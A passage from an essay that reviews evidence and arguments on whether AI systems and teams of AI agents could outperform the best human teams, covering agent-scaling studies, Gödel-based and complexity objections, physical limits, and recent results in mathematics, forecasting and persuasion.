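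In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compared adding agents with letting a single agent reason for longer. According to Imas and colleagues, he found that adding agents gave roughly half the gain. They also take from his work an estimate that a team's output grows with its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents would produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one. They think this probably understates the value of teams because it leaves out the time teams save.

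Longer reasoning has diminishing returns too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) on four benchmarks. It measured progress in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent repeated attempts gain exactly 400 points whenever the budget grows tenfold. When ten attempts compete against one more, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one in favour of the ten. The agents that kept working on one solution eventually had no lasting advantage over this rate of improvement. An operator with a large budget may then do as well by starting fresh copies as by letting one continue.

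Teams can do better than separate copies, at least up to a certain size. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, into teams of equal size. Teams of an intermediate size did better than either 100 separate agents or one team of 100. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 20 of them achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the teams' score, compared with 0.64% for separate agents.

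At equal cost, teams of ten also overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. But the study priced the small model by the computer time it used and the OpenAI model by its price per token, which may include a profit, so the comparison could favor the small model.

### Teams that learn to cooperate

People don't have to design the teams of agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, called such cooperation very difficult to train. Imas and colleagues, citing an interview with him, say one difficulty is that the agents easily settle into working independently. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had expected that people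 would need to design organizations for agents for some time to come, but he withdrew that view in *The Dot and the Swarm*.

The most detailed public measurements come from *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained a medium-sized model with 120 billion parameters to work as a lead agent with up to eight specialists. All the agents were copies with the same parameters and differed only in their instructions and in what they had read and done so far. They shared files and a message board, and each could read a full record of any other's work. After each task, training gave every agent the same reward for the team's result, without estimating each agent's contribution.

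The full team beat a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. It scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, against 23.8% for the single copy, and 42.5% on financial analysis, against 38.1%. Using the team didn't help on the coding benchmarks.

Much of the gain came from extra computing power. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Eight independent attempts, with a selector choosing among them, scored about as well as the team. The team's clearer advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed, and in just over half the time the eight independent attempts needed. On one set of long tasks, teams with two or four specialists were slower at first because they spent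 time planning, but they overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours.

Training made a large difference. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same arrangement without this training, each model's scores fell on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. With training, agents reviewed each other's work in 67% of runs, up from 40%, and more teams chose a plan of building, testing and reviewing over one that split the product into components. The results of 2025 may therefore have been poor partly because the models had never been trained to work together.

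### Speed and intelligence

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mostly add speed. They can finish many problems sooner, he writes, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He disputes a group of forecasts in which huge numbers of copies accelerate AI research. He finds that the gains from 100 agents in experiments are far smaller than those forecasts assume, and that the difference grows to several orders of magnitude when extrapolated to a billion agents. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in how agents divide problems.

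Most of the measurements so far fit Naam's view, including those on the trained team. His extension to a billion agents is much less certain, since it goes ten million times beyond the hundred agents in his first comparison, and he says there is less experimental data than he would like. Better training could also change the curve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that forecasts of technological progress in general need to estimate how fast our ability to use a lot of research effort at once improves, as well as how fast the supply of effort grows.

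The best evidence against Naam is OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that produced the final proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and Understanding AI reports that the work took just a few days. Small experiments with debate on multiple-choice questions could easily miss an ability that appears only at this scale.

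How much the teamwork contributed is unclear. A proper test would compare the team with the same model using the same total computing power, either as a single agent or as 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. Imas and colleagues report that Brown, who has good reason to value this work, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long stretch of work. That supports Naam's view that the underlying model matters more than the number of copies.

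But his distinction between speed and intelligence matters less in a contest with a deadline. If 10,000 agents work for three days without duplicating anything, they do as much work as one agent at the same speed would do in about 82 years. A human team that solved the same problem in a year would beat the single agent but lose to the group, even if the single agent would eventually have had all the same ideas as the group.

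### Which tasks divide well

Copies are most useful when a job splits into parts that need little communication and someone can easily check the results. For example, copies can divide up 10,000 court records to search for a particular clause, and a lawyer can verify what they find. Trying many routes to a proof also divides well if a computer can check the proof, since failed attempts do no harm. Zarov and colleagues likewise found the largest gains on knowledge work that agents could split between them.

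Jobs with a long chain of dependent steps are hard to split among copies. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, of which 90 can be split up and 10 must be done in order. Ten copies would take 19 hours, and 1,000 copies about 10.1. A million copies would save only a few more minutes. Time spent waiting for an experiment limits the speedup in the same way.

Some programming tasks are easier to divide among copies than others. The copies can easily share the work of finding flaws in 500 separate programs, but to design one program whose parts must all fit together, they have to keep track of one another's decisions.

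Copies also add little when the model tends to get a judgment wrong and nobody can check it, such as whether a new product will sell. A human team with more varied experience could judge better even if every member were worse than the machine. The operator could try to get the same variety by mixing models from different companies, but then it would be harder to say that a single system had beaten the team.

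## Arguments about whether any machine could do it

Nobody has built a machine that outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task, so the case that one is possible has to start from general facts about brains and computers. The usual argument has five steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it does intellectual work.
2. A computer could in principle reproduce the process by which the brain does this work.
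3. People can find a program that does the work, and can run it with a realistic amount of data, time and computing power.
4. The human brain is not the best possible, so some programs would do better than any person.
5. Groups of such machines could do better than groups of people.

Most critics of AI accept that the brain does the thinking. Anaesthetics that act on the brain stop thought, and damage to particular regions can remove particular abilities, such as speech. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does part of the thinking would reject the argument at this point.

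The claim that a computer could reproduce what a brain does rests on the conjecture that a Turing machine, given enough time and memory, can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein and colleagues call this conjecture widely accepted but not undisputed. A program that simulated a brain would repeatedly compute the brain's next state from its present one. The output of an intellectual task is information, so a simulated person who multiplies 17 by 23 gets 391, just as a real one does. People sometimes object that a simulated storm gets no one wet, but an intellectual task doesn't require a physical effect of that kind.

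A program can exist in principle without anyone ever finding it. For example, a perfect strategy for chess exists, but nobody has come close to writing it down. A brain simulation might also need more computers than anyone could build. Several of the most serious objections are therefore about whether people can find the program and run it.

The reason to expect programs to surpass humans is that evolution worked under tight restrictions. The brain had to run on about 20 watts, fit through the birth canal and help its owner survive and reproduce. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. These conditions are very unlikely to have produced the best possible mathematician. Go programs have already shown that human champions were well short of the best possible play in that game. Genewein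 and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if we count groups of machines. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine where it stops.

The argument about individuals can also be applied to a whole team. Twelve specialists, with their notes and laptops, are a physical system too. If a computer could simulate one brain, a bigger computer could simulate twelve different ones. Each would have its own blind spots, so the team would be less prone to the shared mistakes that copies of one machine tend to make. If the computer ran them ten times as fast, the simulated team would do ten weeks of thinking in one. It would then beat the original team whenever there was a deadline and more thinking helped, even though no member of the simulated team was cleverer than the person it copied. Hardly anyone expects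 engineers to reach general machine intelligence this way, but anyone who accepts that fast brain simulation is possible has little reason to regard the best human team as the limit of what a machine could do.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no computer could reproduce human mathematical thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both men relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

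Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are lists of starting assumptions with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system S that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this statement is not provable in S". If S proved it, S would have proved something false. So if S is consistent, the statement is unprovable in S and therefore true.

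The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out Lucas's reasoning. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so we could write them down as a formal system. The machine can prove exactly what that system can prove, so it can't prove the system's Gödel sentence. A person can see that the sentence is true, so the person is not that machine. Engineers could add the sentence to the machine's assumptions, but this would create a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

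Lucas claimed only that for each machine there is one respect in which the mind does better, not that minds are better than machines in general. Even one such respect would refute the claim that a machine could outperform the best human teams at every intellectual task.

The main reply is that a person can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. If his own mind works like a formal system, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that he can't prove that system's consistency using only its own rules.

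Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove that we live on Mars, whereas people who find a contradiction in their beliefs usually try to remove it. He also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But a necessary assumption can still be false, and a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. A contributor to *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a 2006 exchange on a mailing list for logicians, pointed out that Frege, Church and Quine seriously proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent. If some of the best logicians couldn't recognise inconsistency in their own work, it is hard to believe that people in general always can.

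The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected instead that Lucas needs to know the system in detail to construct its Gödel sentence, and the system that describes a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. We could then be machines without being able to write down our own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not Turing Machines*, called Benacerraf's objection misconceived and argued that at least an intuitionist, who ties mathematical truth to proof, can answer the worry about consistency. Even so, Wright remained incredulous about Lucas's argument as a whole.

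The formal system in Lucas's argument also may not describe what the machine believes. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* points out that the low-level operations behind an intuitive insight need not resemble the steps of a proof. A computer's chips can do their arithmetic flawlessly while the language model running on them calls the same number prime in one answer and composite in the next. The model's assertions are then inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

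*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies the incompleteness results to language models and grants that human reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite system of this kind. Humans would have an advantage only if their reasoning were not such a system, as Penrose believes. He holds that consciousness comes from quantum processes that no computer can simulate. Even if he is right, engineers might be able to build a device that uses those processes, in which case his argument would rule out only digital computers.

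### Are brains too complex to model?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is a physical system, but in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they deny that anyone can model it well enough to give a machine general intelligence. They classify the brain as a complex system, like the weather or an economy. Such a system keeps changing in response to its surroundings, so records of its past behaviour are an unreliable guide to its future. They argue that every computer program is a mathematical model, and that mathematics has no adequate models of such systems.

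Their point about prediction is strong. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements 1,000 times more accurate would then extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Predicting what a particular person will say a month from now may well be just as hopeless.

Solving a problem is different from predicting how a particular brain will solve it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Two engineers can find the same fault in a bridge design even though their brains differ in many details and neither could predict the other's thoughts.

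Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, where they expect machines to succeed, while most human work is open-ended. But open-ended conversation was one of their main examples of something machines would never master, and language models have made that example much less convincing. A defender can still argue that fluent conversation falls short of mastery, particularly over months with the same person. The objection is then a forecast about how far present methods will go, and no longer follows from the mathematics of complex systems alone.

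Complexity also limits human teams. No group of economists can forecast an economy precisely, so a machine could make poor forecasts and still outperform the group.

### A proof that learning from examples is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that engineers can't produce humanlike thinking by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the computation would take far too long. They don't object to the idea that thinking is a form of computation, which they consider useful for explaining the mind.

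They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which supplies pairs of situations and behaviours, such as a question and a person's answer to it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a humanlike way more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

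- s is a situation drawn from D, and A(s) is what the program does in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be suitable in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the required margin over chance. It may shrink as the size n of the situations grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

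This standard is very low. If 4 out of 100 possible replies would be suitable, random choice succeeds 4% of the time, so with a margin of one percentage point the program has to succeed only 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. If the task is intractable even by this standard, any more ambitious task is too.

The proof connects this task to another problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, we are given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and have to decide which of two cases holds. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data, we could give it these examples. If it produced a program that beat chance, we would know that a good predictor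 exists, while repeated failure would suggest that none does. Her method would therefore quickly solve a problem that is thought to have no fast solution.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the words "on any data". The proof works only if D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For instance, someone's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. The proof shows that for every learning method there is some distribution it can't learn in a reasonable time, but not that human behaviour is one of these.

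A cryptographic hash function scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and it can produce examples that nobody can learn from. We have no reason to think that the answers to everyday questions are similarly impossible to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would apply equally to tasks that programs can learn. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on a standard collection of photographs", yet programs learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

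Defenders might try to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable, perhaps because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps can go into the training data and make learning easier. If the algorithm exists as computer code, that code can go into the data too. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, failure would be no surprise.

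Neerlandistiek (2024) summarises the theorem with the condition that there are no additional assumptions about the class of models, but every practical learning method makes such assumptions. For example, the networks that first succeeded with photographs had a design suited to images. Guerzhoy believes that any repaired proof would have to deal with such assumptions and define "humanlike" precisely. He adds that nobody has proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn either, so the question remains open in mathematics.

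Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that even a slight advantage over chance is out of reach. Their success doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, because intractability describes how the required effort grows as the situations get larger. The theorem also concerns humanlike behaviour, and a machine can outperform people without behaving like them. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess without studying any human games.

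### Deutsch on what people can understand

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that a computer could do everything a brain does, but he denies that a machine could understand things that people in principle can't. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory. He argued that people can extend both with technology, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

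The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers will help us understand those parts. If the limit is anything else, some of the world has no explanation we could ever grasp, a claim he considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

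*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that what a system could do with unlimited resources is a poor guide to what it can actually do. The same objection applies to Hassabis's comparison of the brain with a Turing machine. A reader in the online discussion adds that following the steps of a computation is different from understanding it. A small child can learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing what they are for, but if she forgot a rule, she could not work it out again.

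To test the claim, Patel cited a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults could not find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain defects. In his view, the rest lack knowledge and a reason to acquire it, much as someone may wish to speak Mandarin but not enough to learn it.

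Even if Deutsch is right that nothing in a machine's work is beyond people in principle, learning takes time, and a contest has a deadline. Suppose a machine designs a reactor and supplies a million-line proof that the design is safe. An engineer who can check 200 lines a day would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. Twenty engineers could finish in a year, though none of them would have read the whole proof. If the decision is due in 30 days, the machine has still outperformed the team.

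Deutsch accepts that some route-planning problems would take people longer than the age of the universe. He proposes speeding up human thinking, but if a team of engineers could keep up only by adding the machine's hardware to their brains, the original team would have lost. His position is therefore compatible with a machine that outperforms every present-day team at every task. It matters more for what happens once such a machine exists, because if he is wrong, people may have to rely on discoveries they could not understand however long they studied.

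He expects true AI to arrive through a jump to general explanatory ability, and he doesn't think that chatbots get closer to it by becoming better at imitating people.

### The abstraction barrier

A language model learns from text in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force, price and gene. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on such text can recombine these concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. If it holds, a single machine could match people and exceed them in speed and memory, but a human team would still outperform it whenever a task required a fundamentally new concept. Genewein and colleagues include the barrier among the possible obstacles to superintelligence, but add that large groups of machines might exceed the human level anyway.

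One of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, bases the hypothesis on a philosophical argument he developed in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). The voltage in a circuit varies continuously. Engineers decide that anything above a certain level counts as 1 and anything below it as 0, and nothing in the physics singles out that level. Lerchner concludes that computation depends on someone who already has experiences and concepts, whom he calls the mapmaker. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* summarises his view as implying that computation can't account for where consciousness comes from.

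Even if the argument is right about consciousness, it may have little bearing on performance. If a computer prints a theory that predicts the orbits of planets better than the old one, its predictions are better no matter who assigned meanings to the voltages, and human readers can understand the theory even if the computer doesn't.

Neil Lawrence gives a more practical reason to expect a barrier. He argues that people take in and pass on information slowly compared with how much they process internally, which forces them to compress what they know into deep models and abstractions. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never need to do this. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human text seem able to reason with human abstractions to at least some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

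They also imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but text containing only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. That is hard to dispute, but a team of scholars with the same books would be just as unlikely to arrive at it. People needed more than 200 years, and many experiments, to get from Newton's laws to Einstein's.

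Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer version, in which an AI system is given the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and tested on whether it comes up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that the systems of the time clearly could not. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, provided that the training text included nothing written later, such as a modern preface or a wrongly dated document. Failure would be much weaker evidence for it, since nearly every physicist of the period also failed to find the theory.

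Evidence could also come from mathematics, if a machine introduced a definition that nobody had used before and mathematicians in several fields adopted it because it made their proofs shorter. A proof of an old conjecture isn't enough, because mathematicians may already have had every concept the proof needs. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly below the level of introducing new concepts. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of possibilities, and creating a new one. They classify AlphaGo's surprise move against Lee Sedol in 2016 and AlphaFold's protein structures as exploration.

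Anyone testing whether a machine can produce new ideas has to decide in advance what counts as new. Calculus built on earlier work on tangents and areas, so a standard that rules out recombinations of earlier ideas could rule out Newton's work too.

A third test would avoid human concepts altogether by training a system on recordings of colliding objects, without any text. Engineers could then check whether the system discovers a quantity such as momentum and uses it to predict new collisions. Genewein and colleagues think that overcoming the barrier may require learning from raw data and from interaction with the world. If such training worked, the barrier would be a limit of learning from text rather than of machines in general.

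### Limits on every intelligence

Physics limits what any machine can do, but most of these limits apply to people as well and are far beyond what a brain achieves. Genewein and colleagues list several of them:

- No signal travels faster than light. A message needs at least 0.067 seconds to get halfway round the world. For a machine that thought 1,000 times faster than a person, this would be like waiting more than a minute for each message.
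- Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Twenty watts, the power of a human brain, would pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures every second.
- Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at roughly 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter.
- The Bekenstein bound caps the amount of information that a region of space can hold with a given amount of energy.
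- Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system as sensitive as the weather.
- Some arrangements of matter can't be built with the space and energy available, and building the others takes time.

Slow experiments hold back both machines and human teams, as when a drug takes 60 days to show an effect in mice. This reduces the machine's lead but doesn't put people ahead. If a team needs nine months for thinking and three for experiments, a machine that thought 100 times faster would still need just over three months, compared with the team's twelve.

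A limit would favour people only if it restricted machines but not brains. Penrose's proposed physics would restrict digital computers in this way, and so would an abstraction barrier that no form of training could overcome. The evidence for either is weak. Energy use is a more ordinary possibility. Genewein and colleagues grant that analog computation, which works with continuous quantities instead of digits, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The brains of a team of twelve run on about 240 watts, while a large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts. This difference could decide a contest in which both sides were limited to the same small amount of energy. It would matter less if only the quality of the result counted, and engineers can also build analog machines.

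None of these limits settles whether a machine could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain. A theorem could rule out a useful ability only if it showed that a problem is hard and has no good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues think theory offers few such results. They write that for many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

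## Results so far against experts and teams outside programming

By late 2026, AI systems had beaten trained people at several kinds of intellectual work besides programming, but most of those people worked alone. Contests with organized teams are rare. People's time, tools and pay also vary so much that a win in one field may mean far less than a win in another.

### Mathematics problems with known answers

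In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between eight human teams and a language model. Each team had four or five members, roughly half undergraduates who excelled at mathematics and half specialists with graduate training. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

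In a contest against eight human teams on 23 FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 5, or 22%. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one of them got right. The 19% is probably too low for a well-chosen team, because no team had a specialist in each of the four advanced subjects. The 35% favors the humans, because it gives them up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI put the human level for this contest at 20% to 30%. More time would probably have helped the teams, while the model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

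Models have improved greatly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 8 of 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest set in two runs combined. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems are now too easy to show differences between the best systems. The MIT teams never attempted these problems, so the score is better evidence of progress between models than of how Astra compares with a team.

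### Open problems

Open problems are a harder test, because no complete solution exists for a model to copy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 that were still open. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It got one attempt, with no human help and a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours.

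GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to 5. All of Astra's attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing.

One of the five problems dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two groups of numbers have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The goal is to find how small the largest number can be. With powers of 2, the largest number is half of 2^n, and mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about 22% of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed percentage of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the percentage can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough.

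Nobody has solved an open problem, so a machine that fails to solve one has done no worse than people have. Astra's score of 3% is therefore not a poor result compared with people, and a team of experts with the same $300 and 72 hours would very likely have scored zero. Astra solved problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve, which in one way is more impressive than beating a single team. But those mathematicians presumably worked separately, over decades, and on many other things.

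The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published, so the systems can do worse than the mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten such problems in the second round, and thirty expert referees graded the solutions in a double-blind review. The systems received at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. On the other three, the mathematicians who supplied the problem had done better than all four systems.

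### The October manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs by an AI model. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks 68 conjectures, listed 17 as solved, many through this release. The count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI.

Many of these proofs come with a Lean version, so a computer can rule out gaps in the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in writing about ten results that OpenAI had announced in August. None of those ten had been peer reviewed at the time.

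In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had actually found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", but he described the August 2026 results as "big news".

Costs are hard to compare too. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each, at an existing model's prices. In the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, each of Astra's two solutions cost about $10,000, including the budget for its 66 failures. The problems were different, but part of the gap may come from failed attempts that OpenAI did not report. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind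 their most impressive results.

### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", and "particularly teams", at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interest. The quoted wording comes from a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil. The prediction about forecasting is plausible because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be.

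In the best test against a team, the humans won narrowly. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with a group of leading bots, most of which combined language models with news searches. The 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, covered politics, business, science and many other subjects. Metaculus pooled the forecasts within each team, for example by taking the median probability on yes-or-no questions.

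On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03, a clear loss. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close.

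People looked stronger in individual comparisons, where nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while pools of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger pools did worse, probably because the added bots were weaker. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck strongly affects who wins. The win probably wasn't only luck, since an AI had also come third in the spring.

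*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. It says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so a person who beats the bots may have had AI help. The bots' greatest advantage is speed, since they can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

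The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, a company with a model in the comparison, notes that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, with the best AIs within its margin of error. The superforecasters had also last answered questions in 2024, and those questions were different from the ones the AIs answered.

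Forecasting tests on events that have already happened are weak evidence, because a model may have read about the outcome during training or may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects several such tests as proof that any bot forecasts as well as a superforecaster, partly for this reason.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false and others as soon to be false. That seems premature for forecasting. The prediction was about political events and above all about teams, while the Cup ranked individual entrants on a mixture of subjects. In the spring, a human team was still level with the bots or slightly ahead. But the bots closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year, and anyone who expects the prediction to hold for another year needs a reason to think the bots will stop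 there, such as a ceiling on accuracy.

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how unemployment would differ with and without a tax. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. These forecasts are also hard to score, because we only see one of the two outcomes.

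### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person working alone or one of several AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which.

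The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many points further the AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | 4 days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
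| 19 professional fundraisers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead over the debaters from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the improvement in their own results was small enough to be due to chance.

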